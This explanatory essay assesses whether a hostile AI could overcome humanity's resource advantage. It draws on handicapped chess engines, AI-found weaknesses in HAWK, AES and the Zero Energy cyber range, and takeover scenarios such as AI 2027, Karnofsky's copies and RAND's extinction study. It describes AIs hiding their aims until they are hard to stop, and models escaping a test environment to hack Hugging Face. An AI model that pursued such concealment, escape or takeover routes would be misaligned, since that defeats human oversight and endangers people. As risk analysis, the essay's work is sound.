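At queen odds, titotal tried to avoid serious mistakes and exchange pieces at every opportunity. Beginners learn to count a pawn as one point, a knight or bishop as three, a rook as five and a queen as nine. On this count, titotal started with 39 points against 30, a lead of 30%. Once each side had lost its knights and bishops, the count was 27 against 18, a lead of 50%, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with. Removing one of Stockfish's rooks instead helped less, because rooks start in the corners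 and usually come into play late, so titotal was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms for the first part of the game.

titotal concluded that some disadvantages are too great for any intelligence to overcome. If people discovered a rogue AI early, it might have every army in the world against it while it still relied on people for electricity. titotal also inferred that a less intelligent AI under human control might defeat a more intelligent rogue one. But titotal did not claim to know what would correspond to a queen in such a conflict, except that it would have to be much more than a 30% advantage, since generals have won battles when heavily outnumbered.

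### A forecast about grandmasters

In the same year, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* predicted what would happen if a much better player received queen odds. The prediction also appears in an excerpt, *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, and rests on a short calculation:

AlphaZero's estimated rating: 3500

Cost of a missing queen, at about 200 rating points per pawn: about 2000

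Effective rating without a queen: 3500 − 2000 = 1500

Grandmasters, who hold the highest title in chess, typically have ratings of 2500 or more. The excerpt therefore predicted that a grandmaster would "reliably crush" AlphaZero at queen odds, and concluded that "superintelligence is not omnipotence". If the grandmaster is rated 1000 points higher, the Elo formula gives AlphaZero about one point in every 317 games.

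Nobody tested AlphaZero at queen odds. The calculation assumes that an engine's skill at even chess carries over to handicap chess, and that a missing queen lowers that skill by a fixed amount.

### Why Stockfish was a poor test

Stockfish chooses the move that works best against its opponent's best replies. This makes sense in an even game, because a trap often leaves the player who set it worse off if the opponent avoids it. But an engine playing without its queen is losing against the best replies whatever it plays. It can win only if its opponent makes mistakes, so it should look for positions where people tend to make them. Stockfish does not do this, and it lets its opponent exchange pieces and simplify the game.

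One reader of titotal's essay compared Stockfish to an AI that is planning a takeover but does not send a dangerous recipe to a laboratory, because it assumes the staff are as clever as it is and would see what the recipe was for. titotal had also suspected that a human grandmaster might do better than Stockfish in handicap games by choosing positions that an amateur finds difficult. When titotal was a child, their father, a tournament player much weaker than any modern engine, won many games without a queen.

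Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, measured how much worse a chess program does when it assumes a strong opponent. The tests used Leela Chess Zero, a free program that volunteers built on AlphaZero's published method. Leela examines possible continuations one position at a time. On each player's turn, it spends a growing share of its search on the moves that have turned out best for that player. The longer it searches, the stronger the replies it predicts, until it has found the answer to each of its own traps and stops setting them.

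Joshi's remedy was to limit how much the imagined opponent improves. After the search has visited one of the opponent's turns a set number of times, it records how often it has tried each reply. From then on it picks replies at random in those proportions, including the bad ones. The engine's own moves go on improving, while the imagined opponent keeps making mistakes. Against a fixed opponent at queen odds, the two kinds of search won these shares of their games:

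| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the ordinary search, increasing the computing 25-fold from 800 positions made the engine play worse. titotal had also played a version of Stockfish that searched deeper, and still beat it easily when it started without its queen. Joshi's figures suggest that the engine was calculating the wrong thing, so titotal's result is weaker evidence than it seemed that no amount of calculation could make up for a queen.

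### Engines trained for handicaps

The Leela volunteers began with a setting called contempt, which makes the program treat its opponent as weaker. According to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, a forum thread, they then trained networks for particular handicaps, and these were much stronger. The ordinary networks had played poorly from unfamiliar starting positions. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that when both bishops were missing, the program seemed to "hallucinate them back into existence".

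*Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes Lc0 networks that learned from games at knight odds against a program that imitates strong human players. One of them played 18 games, starting without a knight, against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, who had 15 minutes a game plus ten seconds a move. It won 14, drew two and lost two. The best earlier result against grandmasters at that speed was Komodo Dragon's three wins, eight draws and ten losses.

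These engines play differently from Stockfish. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that creating and maintaining tension matters much more in odds chess than finding the best moves. An engine that is already a knight down will often give up another pawn or two to get winning chances. It also avoids exchanges, for the same reason titotal sought them.

In 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess, played three matches against the Leela bots, which play on the website Lichess. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025), by a grandmaster who helps to run the bots, reports the first match. Nakamura had three minutes a game plus two seconds a move. He won the first game at knight odds. He had meant to play only three games, but he kept going in search of a second win and didn't get one. He still did much better than other players from the world's top 50,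 who had scored 4% in 80 games with no wins.

Nakamura then tried a bigger handicap, as Kaufman (2025) recounts in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*:

| Leela's missing piece | Speed | Nakamura's result |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | 1 win, 2 draws, 13 losses |
| Rook | 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | 2 wins, 5 draws, 7 losses |
| Queen | Bullet, usually about a minute a game | Match drawn |

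Another member of the forum thought that such trickery worked well on people but probably not on other programs. Kaufman replied that avoiding exchanges helps against any opponent, because it is better to be behind by nine to eight than by five to four. In the team's tests, the bots did about as well against programs that imitate people as against people of the same strength. If that is right, their success depends only on the opponent making mistakes, not on a weakness peculiar to human psychology.

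In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could win a 30-game match at "queen for knight", where Leela starts without its queen and the human without one knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, played with three minutes a game and no added time. Most were against International Masters, who rank just below grandmasters. Kaufman then allowed an extra second a move. Several grandmasters still failed before Jeffery Xiong, whose official rating at fast chess was over 2700, claimed the prize with a total score of 20 to 14, despite losing more games than he won on his first day.

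### What extra time is worth

All of these games except Lenderman's were very fast, and having only a few seconds a move makes people play much worse but affects an engine far less. Kaufman (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, says that a strong grandmaster with three minutes a game plays about as well as a 2200-rated player with half an hour. A sceptic in the same discussion complained that such results prove nothing, because it is too easy to overlook something obvious at that speed.

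A tournament in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025 answered much of this complaint. The human players had 90 minutes a game plus 30 seconds a move, with prize money for wins and draws to make sure they tried. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes 31 games in which Leela started without a rook, against 17 people with ratings from 1900 to 2463. Leela won 18 games, drew eight and lost five. It played at blitz speed, in up to 12 games at once, on a single home computer.

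The five people who won had to play extremely well. Lichess scores accuracy by comparing a player's moves with Stockfish's analysis. All five winners scored at least 97%, while some players lost with 92%. Leela seldom won because its opponent made an obvious blunder. The positions were so complicated that the human usually overlooked something eventually. Many of the players were teenagers, whose ratings often lag behind their real strength, so Leela's result may have been better than it looks.

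More time still made a large difference. In fast games at rook odds against members of the world's top 50, Leela had performed like a player rated 2909. In Jerusalem its performance rating was almost 600 points lower, at 2321, though the two sets of opponents were very different. Time had also helped people at knight odds. In January 2025 the grandmaster Joel Benjamin was leading Leela 4 to 3 with one slow game left, according to the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). The team upgraded the bots' search the following month.

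Kaufman's reports and the challenge results give rough estimates of how good a person must be to score 50%:

| Handicap | Time for the human | Rating needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | Blitz | Nearly 2400 |
| Queen for knight | 3 minutes plus 1 second a move | About 2600 |
| Rook | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | About 2400 |
| Knight | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | About 2600 |

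The last figure is the shakiest, because only two of the games in Jerusalem were at knight odds.

By these estimates, the 2023 forecast was wrong about fast games but is probably still right about slow ones. If an engine without its queen plays blitz like someone rated 2400, a grandmaster rated 2500 should score about 64% against it, which is not a crushing result. If slow games lower the engine's rating by 600 points at queen odds, as they seem to at rook odds, its effective rating would be about 1800 and the grandmaster should score about 98%.

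### Casual games online

By December 2025 people had played more than a million games against the Leela bots, about 700,000 of them at queen odds. This is far more data than any tournament can supply, but it is less reliable. Gillen (2025), in *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, sorted one bot's games by handicap, time limit and the human player's rating, and suspected that the results overstated Leela's strength.

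One reason is that people who begin to win consistently tend to stop or move to a smaller handicap, while people who keep losing find it interesting and carry on. Another is that Leela moves quickly and people copy its pace, so they play worse than they would against a human. A reader added that people may resign too early, since the games don't affect their ratings and the bot always accepts a rematch. One enthusiast who played more than a thousand games distorted the results for a whole rating band. Gillen also estimated the bot's rating at each handicap, but guessed that these estimates were a couple hundred points too high.

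The Jerusalem tournament and the prize challenge had stakes and identified players, so they are better evidence. Kaufman, who works on the bots, reported both events, but the games are public, so anyone can replay them.

### Where the limit is

People underestimated how much disadvantage skill can overcome. Joshi notes that before 2023, even the best engines could not consistently beat players rated above 2000 at piece odds. Kaufman wrote in December 2025 that he didn't think anyone had imagined, when the project began two years earlier, that a person would need to be almost an International Master to break even in blitz against an engine playing without a queen.

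Gillen suspects the engines could still improve moderately but not hugely, for example by studying a particular opponent's past games to learn which mistakes that person tends to make. Kaufman expects the odds bots to keep improving faster than engines for ordinary chess.

titotal's more general claim survives, however, because a limit remains. Xiong won his match, and five people won in Jerusalem. One of Gillen's readers, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess, gave up after several losses at queen odds, then managed to beat Leela when it started without its bishops and knights. By the end of such a game the engine has so few possible moves that even a beginner can check each of them for danger. At the extreme, a player with only a king cannot give checkmate at all, however skilled.

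The claim that you cannot expect to beat a superior opponent is false unless it includes a condition about resources. But someone who says that people's advantage in resources would obviously be enough to prevent a takeover is making the same kind of judgement that proved wrong about the queen handicap. The mistake there was to treat the results of an engine that had never practised from a losing position as the most that skill could achieve.

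Leela's improvement also depended on practice, which an AI planning a takeover would largely lack. The volunteers could have two programs play as many handicap games as they needed, and they lost nothing when an idea failed. An AI could practise parts of a takeover, such as breaking into computers or persuading people, but it could not rehearse all of it against the world's governments and then start again.

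### Why there is no exchange rate

Even in chess a queen has no fixed value, which makes it hard to say how many power stations or army divisions would correspond to one. titotal scored 90% against an engine rated 3549 that played without its queen. By the Elo formula, the engine was playing like someone rated about 720, so the queen was worth about 2800 rating points in those games. The 2023 forecast put it at about 2000. In December 2024 the Leela Chess Zero team estimated that each point of material was worth roughly 70 rating points against its bot, which would make a queen, at nine points, worth 630. The value depends on the engine, the time limit and the opponent. Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, thinks that handicaps matter more the better the players are, because it takes skill to use extra material.

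Even these rough estimates took many games from the same starting positions, and there have been no wars with AIs to learn from.

The handicaps are also small compared with the one an AI might face. By the piece values taught to beginners, an engine without its queen still has 77% of its opponent's material. The largest handicap that Gillen studied, a queen and both rooks, leaves it with 51%. An AI running on a few rented computers would control a tiny fraction of its opponents' resources, and results at queen odds don't show what skill could achieve at that disadvantage.

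On the other hand, an AI might reduce its handicap before anyone knew that a conflict had begun, by doing paid work or persuading people to switch sides. A chess player cannot gain pieces in these ways. Humanity's resources also belong to many different people, who would have to agree to use them against the AI, whereas a chess player controls all the pieces on their side.

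## Cases where experts found no way in and a machine did

People's failure to find a way for software to take over is weaker evidence against takeover if they were likely to miss one that existed. Cryptography and computer security offer a way to estimate how likely that is. Experts in both fields often find no way to break a particular code or system, sometimes after years of trying. AI models have now searched some of the same targets, and the results give a rough idea of how often the experts failed because there was nothing to find.

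### HAWK

A digital signature lets a computer check that a message or website comes from its claimed source. A powerful enough quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break most signature schemes now in use, so in 2022 the American standards agency NIST asked for new schemes that would resist such attacks. One proposal, HAWK, survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that halves HAWK's effective key strength. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. One researcher, who was not an expert in HAWK's branch of cryptography, worked with the model, mostly advising it on how to organise the project.

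For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work of recovering a secret key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, about 67 million times fewer. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, and nobody had yet put HAWK into use. Doubling the key size would restore the old strength but remove much of the scheme's advantage over its rivals. Leiden University, which helped develop HAWK, also reports the weakness in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

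The attack on HAWK extends well-known tools and "does not invent fundamentally new mathematics", according to the cryptographer Matthew Green (Green, 2026, *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*). Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry would make an attack possible if somebody could find one efficiently, but they had not settled whether HAWK had one that an attacker could use. The attack is therefore good evidence that experts can miss something within their reach, but weaker evidence that machines will win by means no human could imagine.

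The model, Mythos, also nearly missed the attack. It worked as a team of agents, and the first to investigate the key idea rejected it as infeasible. A second agent found a way to make it work, and after exchanging messages the two agreed they had an attack.

### How hard anyone had looked

Green thinks too few people have studied the mathematical problems behind schemes like HAWK for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. Reviewers had made a worse mistake before, with no AI involved. SIKE, a candidate in an earlier NIST contest, reached the fourth round before researchers showed that a laptop could break it in an hour.

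Green is more confident about standard ciphers, which scramble data with a key that both sides share. Their designers deliberately make them messy and hard to untangle. The most widely used one, AES, has been a standard since 2001 and has withstood every significant attack by researchers, including private testing by the US National Security Agency. Some 25 years of failed attacks on AES are much better evidence of security than two years of failed attacks on HAWK.

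Anthropic also had Mythos work on AES. The full cipher scrambles data in at least ten rounds, and researchers often attack versions with fewer rounds to measure its safety margin. After its first runs, the model reported that it had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find" in the most-studied cipher of its type. The researcher told it to look for new ideas and sent three more similar messages over the next few days. Mythos then found an attack on a seven-round version that is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. The attack still needs far too many encrypted messages to be practical, and it does not break the full cipher.

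A machine's failure to find something can be as misleading as a person's. In the first runs, the model hardly searched AES, on the assumption that such a famous cipher could not be improved on. If the researcher had stopped there, it would have looked as though a very capable model had searched and found nothing.

### A network with no planned way in

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated company networks to test whether AI models can break into them. AISI deliberately left a weak path for the models to find in its earlier networks, but not in Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

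Two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy without human help in every run they completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the numbers:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
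| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

The conditions favoured the attackers. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which would normally make them refuse such work. The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists other limitations of the test. One standard security feature was off for technical reasons, the network was small and had no real users, and the models had a single narrow goal. AISI had also misconfigured the network, so the models could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

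This mistake makes the result weaker evidence that the models can get through well-built defences. But it is also an example of specialists overlooking a way in, despite five months of work and an outside review.

Zero Energy differs from HAWK because its experts had spent their time building defences, and the result mainly shows that they were too confident in them. Someone who had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol would have seen it fail every time and might have concluded that the network was secure. In July 2026 Sol and a more capable unreleased model left a test environment at OpenAI and broke into a real company, Hugging Face, as Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges.

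### The targets that held

HAWK and Zero Energy made news because the models succeeded. Companies have little reason to announce that their model failed to break a code. Anthropic says that the attacks on HAWK and AES were the strongest it had found, and that its improvements on attacks against three other algorithms were fairly limited. A list of successes cannot show how often machines find what experts missed. Measuring that requires choosing the targets in advance and counting the failures too.

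Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026), in *CryptanalysisBench*, did this for cryptography. They collected 191 tasks, mostly from schemes that people had submitted to four NIST contests, and gave them to five AI models. For 49 of the schemes, researchers had already published a practical attack. For nearly all of the other 142, Fluri and colleagues could find no such attack. A model had to submit a working program, which a separate system then tested automatically. Each model had two attempts at a task, and one success was enough:

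| Model | Schemes with a known practical attack that it broke | Other schemes that it broke at full strength |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 65% | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 7.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 86% | 8.9% |

Together, the models broke 14 of the other schemes at full strength, or about one in ten. For the rest, they found no more than the experts had. Of the 14, ten had errors in the sample code that came with the scheme, two had descriptions that left out something important for security, and only two had a flaw in the design itself.

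The column for known attacks helps in judging those failures because it shows how often each model finds an attack that definitely exists, which is the figure needed for Bayes' rule. Mythos 5 found 86% of the known attacks and broke 12 of the other schemes. If it were equally good at finding unknown attacks, there would be about 14 to find (12 / 0.86), which happens to be the number all five models found between them.

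There are probably more than 14. Attacks that people have found are likely to be easier than those they have missed, and the models may have remembered some of them from their training data. Fluri and colleagues checked for this with a scheme called AIMer, since researchers published the attack on it only after the models' training data ended. Four of the six models tested still found an attack under at least one of the test's conditions, so memory does not explain everything. The models also had limited time. When they failed, they had often identified the right weakness but had not turned it into a working program. None broke SIKE in the time allowed, although researchers have already shown how. Fluri and colleagues say that nobody can ever be sure that there is nothing left to find, because some of the schemes may have no practical attack.

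Experts went wrong in different ways on the two design flaws. In a scheme called SpoC, two models independently found the same simple attack, which apparently nobody had published before. In the other scheme, KINDI's designers had left out a standard safeguard because they had a proof that it was unnecessary. A proof is usually better evidence that there is no way in than a failed search, but Mythos 5 found an attack that exposed an error in this one.

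Knowing what experts have tried can also hinder a search. Fluri and colleagues gave one model the published paper on a scheme that it had already broken by itself. The model then pursued the laborious attack described in the paper and missed the one it had found before, which required much less work. Human experts who have all read the same papers may have similar trouble, in which case their failed searches are not independent.

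Ordinary products are easier targets. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, gave models 226 challenges on current software and hardware without planting any flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system. Some challenges could be solved using known flaws, so not all 86 successes involved flaws that experts had missed.

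GPT-6 Astra failed on the other 140 challenges. It solved 63% of those that Irregular had rated easy, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the most difficult class, and it made no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's results therefore don't support the idea that a capable model can get into anything. However, Astra solved 52 of the 192 challenges that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed, so at least 27% of them had a way in that Sol didn't find.

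### From computers to physical control

Codes and computer networks are unusually convenient to search. The models in *CryptanalysisBench* had the full source code of every scheme they attacked. They could test an idea in minutes, lost nothing when it failed, and could run an attack to see whether it worked. HAWK's designers had published a weakened version as a challenge, and Anthropic's program solves it in a few hours, so anyone can check the result.

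Progress is slower without such a test. The improved attack on AES is impossible to carry out, so people had to check its reasoning instead. The model developed the attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in it. Green warns that AI models are better at producing results that merely look real than at producing real ones. An AI planning a takeover would have the same problem with any part of its plan that it could not rehearse.

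Software attacks can have physical effects, as Stuxnet probably did. In an October 2026 test by the American contractor Booz Allen, AI models moved physical equipment in an isolated laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios, and in one case got from a breach at the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. This makes it harder to argue that an AI could break into an office network but would be lost among unfamiliar machines. But moving equipment in a laboratory is far less difficult than running a factory for months while its owners try to take it back.

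HAWK and Zero Energy are good reasons to distrust the argument that an AI could not get into a well-protected network because security experts see no way in. They are barely relevant to doubts about how an AI would keep power stations running or hold territory against an army, because neither attack required anything like that.

Despite such successes, Anthropic claimed that as of July 2026, the month in which it published the HAWK attack, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims that people had not intended. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the evaluation group METR agreed as its best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and was not confident that the company's methods would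 have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though METR says the company removed nothing and the conclusions did not change.

A judgement based on limited capabilities has to be made again when those capabilities grow. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) also found that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, this time from AI doing AI research. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

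## Takeover scenarios: what a described mechanism shows

Critics ask people who think a hostile AI would win to explain how, but they will object whether the explanation is vague or detailed. Saying only that a superintelligence would find a way sounds empty. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, asks how anyone can constructively define something that people cannot yet conceive of. A detailed scenario becomes less probable with each added step, and critics need only attack the weakest one.

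Rendall and colleagues reply to Fearon that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, though that doesn't make it probable. A detailed scenario can show that takeover is possible but is a poor guide to its probability, partly because people misjudge how likely detailed stories are.

### The conjunction fallacy

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. They asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that the two countries would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

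The second figure should have been no higher than the first, because every future with both the invasion and the suspension is also a future with the suspension. Judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone is called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman, who published the results in 1983, thought that the invasion made the suspension easier to believe by giving it a cause. An AI scenario gives a cause for every event, so a reader who finds the scenario gripping should suspect that it is less likely than it feels.

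But the experiment doesn't show which of the two estimates was wrong. The first group may have underestimated the probability of the suspension because they could not think of what would cause it. Someone who cannot see how an AI would take over may likewise underestimate the probability of takeover, and a good scenario could correct that by reminding them of a route they had ignored. Their estimates are inconsistent only if they rate the scenario as more probable than takeover itself. A critic who refutes a scenario lowers the probability of takeover only by as much as that scenario contributed to it.

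One way to limit such errors is to have one group write the stories and another estimate their probability. The American government already requires insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary terrorist attack, for which it specifies the street corner and the hour. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a similar exercise for AI, in which teams would write detailed accounts of disasters and independent insurance underwriters would assign each a probability and a cost. Repeating this would gradually identify dangers that nobody had yet imagined or seen. Carpenter and colleagues expect it to restrain exaggerated fears as well, since underwriters would have to estimate how likely and how costly each feared disaster is.

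They also want the stories to have plenty of causal detail, which seems to have misled the forecasters in Istanbul. The insurers' exercise suggests how to avoid this problem. An attack on that corner at that hour is extremely unlikely, but the details help insurers estimate the losses from attacks of that kind. An AI scenario can serve the same purpose if readers treat its details as examples and assign a probability to the whole class of similar events.

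### Six steps and ten routes

Suppose a scenario has six steps, and each has a 70% chance of succeeding if the steps before it have succeeded. The chance that all six succeed is:

0.7^6 ≈ 0.12

But an AI needs only one plan to work. If there were ten routes of this kind, and they were independent of one another, the chance that at least one would work is:

1 − (1 − 0.7^6)^10 ≈ 0.71

Sotala, in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, makes the many-routes argument at length. "Disjunctive" means that things can go wrong in several ways, any one of which is enough for disaster. Sotala (2018) summarised the chapter in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, which concedes that critics are right to complain about burdensome details in the standard story, where a research group's AI becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over. Sotala therefore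 looks for alternatives at each stage. For example, an AI might not have to escape, because people might release it themselves. They might do so to make money or keep up with competitors, for criminal or ethical reasons, because they trusted it, or because they were dying and had little to lose. An AI that officially only gave advice could also end up in charge if its advice had never been wrong and nobody wanted to risk their job by ignoring it.

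How much such a list adds depends on what its items have in common. Having several possible reasons for releasing an AI makes that one step more likely, but a released AI would still have to complete the rest of the plan. Sotala's earlier *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) gives four ways in which AI could gain a decisive advantage over humans. In three of them, an AI quickly becomes much more capable by using plentiful hardware, running faster or improving its own design. In the fourth, people gradually hand over more of the economy to AI. If such rapid gains were impossible, the first three routes would all fail.

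The probability for ten routes of six steps falls quickly as they come to share more of their steps:

| Steps that all ten routes share | Chance that at least one route works |
|---|---|
| None | 71% |
| One | 59% |
| Three | 34% |
| All six | 12% |

If the routes share three steps, adding more routes cannot raise the chance of success above 34%, because that is the chance that all three shared steps succeed. If the routes share all six steps, or always succeed or fail together for some other reason, ten routes give the same chance of success as one.

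Routes can also be correlated without sharing a step. Suppose nobody knows how large the AI's advantage would be, and it is equally likely that every step has a 90% chance of success or that every step has a 50% chance. The average chance per step is still 70%, but a single route now works 27% of the time, more than twice as often as before, while the chance that at least one of ten works falls from 71% to 57%. Uncertainty about the AI's ability thus makes each scenario more likely than multiplying the average chances suggests, but a long list of scenarios adds less to the overall chance of success.

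The 71% is also only the chance that a working route exists, and the AI would still have to choose it. If the AI picked one of the ten routes at random and people would stop it permanently after one failed attempt, its chance of success would be 12%, and a longer list would not raise it. The AI could do better by judging beforehand which routes were good, switching routes when a step failed, or failing unnoticed. All of these take skill, so the many-routes argument depends on the AI's capability as well as the number of routes.

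Sotala adds further routes by including catastrophes that fall short of takeover. An AI could cause one with only a "major strategic advantage", enough to put human society at serious risk, even if it could not dominate the world. Including these routes is reasonable when estimating the risk of catastrophe. But an AI that destroyed much of civilisation and itself along with it would not have taken over, so the extra routes do not make takeover more likely.

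### Exotic technology

Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* describes an AI that designs microscopic machines and gets people who don't know what they are making to produce the first ones. The machines then build copies of themselves. He offered this as a lower bound, meaning that a real superintelligence would find a method at least as effective.

titotal, who is a computational physicist as well as a chess player, investigated the idea in 2023. Yudkowsky had sometimes called the machines "diamondoid bacteria", after the diamond-like material they would consist of. titotal found that only a few researchers had ever worked on assembling such materials atom by atom, that their work had largely stalled, and that they had come nowhere near building a working machine. titotal has also argued that a very clever AI could not replace the missing experiments with pure thought, since exact calculations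 for large numbers of atoms soon become too long for any computer.

This is a serious objection to that scenario. It does not rule out all such machines, since living cells show that tiny machines can copy themselves, but cells are not made of diamond and cannot be directed to take over a planet. The objection also weakens the claim about a lower bound. If the machines are not feasible, they do not guarantee that an AI has at least one option, and believers can only assert, without support, that it would find something.

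### Familiar means

Other scenarios require no new science and rely on stealth, an idea summed up in the slogan "Stuxnet, not Skynet". Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films, wages open war with robot soldiers, whereas Stuxnet did its damage while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. In a typical scenario, companies and governments compete by giving AI systems more and more control over their factories and weapons. The systems are secretly hostile and report that all is well until they no longer need people. This requires thousands of people in rival organisations to overlook the danger, or see it and fail to act, perhaps for years, which is doubtful.

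Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that a large enough population of hostile AIs would threaten civilisation even if none of them was cleverer than people. Because models take far less computing power to run than to train, he estimated that whoever trained the first AI with human-level abilities could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. These copies could earn money, break into computer systems, recruit human allies, do military research and try to set up a base that people could not easily shut down.

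Karnofsky's scenario relies on the number of AI copies, and on their wanting the same thing and working together. It therefore avoids the question of how much extra intelligence helps, which Grace and titotal both raised. The base is harder to believe in, because Lee's argument that people would notice and stop anyone who secretly built an army also applies to it. Karnofsky's estimate also assumed that the developer would let a hostile AI use all of those computers, or would fail to prevent it.

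### Stories with dates

*AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is the best-known scenario that gives dates. A fictional American company uses AI agents to automate its own research, and in 2027 they produce a system that hides its real aims. The company finds evidence of this, and the scenario then has two endings. In one, the government fears losing to China, so it keeps using the system and gives it wider powers. Robots take over the physical work, and when the AI no longer needs people, it kills them. In the other, the company slows down and builds a safer system, and humans stay in control.

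Even at publication, some of the authors thought the main events were more likely to happen after 2027. By the end of 2025 they had moved their forecasts for fully automated coding to around 2030 or later, and they have continued to revise them. The revisions count against the authors' skill at predicting dates. Critics sometimes also treat them as a refutation of the scenario, but a plan that would work in 2027 would still work if the AI arrived three years late, unless people used the time to prepare.

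Scenarios with dates are easier to test than vaguer ones, because readers can check the early predictions before the later ones are due. The later events in *AI 2027* depend on AI agents being useful for AI research, and agents have become important to it. That supports the first part of the story, about what companies would do with better AI, but it is little evidence about the last part, where the AI defeats everybody.

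The scenarios differ in technology and timing, but in all of them an AI hides its aims until it is hard to stop. Critics may therefore achieve more by attacking the steps that many scenarios share than by looking for the weakest step in each. A good reason to think that people would always discover a hostile AI early would weaken every scenario, while refuting the microscopic machines rules out only one.

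### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer, the RAND scientist who thought it almost impossible to switch off AI worldwide, describes a more systematic search that he led. His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician was sceptical, and tried to disprove its own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they counted only complete extinction.

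The team examined three dangers that people already regard as threats to the species:

- **Nuclear war.** They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction, even if it could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. People are too numerous and live too far apart.
- **Engineered disease.** They could not rule this out. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, and a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive.
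- **Deliberate heating of the planet.** Ordinary climate change would not be enough. Enormous quantities of much stronger greenhouse gases could in principle make the Earth uninhabitable, but somebody would have to produce them without being stopped.

According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the full report calls the last case "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". It adds that AI's role is unclear. The team therefore came close to refuting their own hypothesis, but with a scenario whose hardest work might not require an AI. Vermeer concludes that extinction by AI would be very hard to bring about but is not absurd.

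In all three scenarios, an AI would need to aim at extinction, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep going without human support. None of the three disasters could cause extinction by accident. Because the routes share these requirements, they are far from independent, and an AI that could not survive without people would fail at all of them. The report notes that an adversary might combine methods, so that one reached people another had missed. Multiplying and adding probabilities for separate routes leaves out such combinations.

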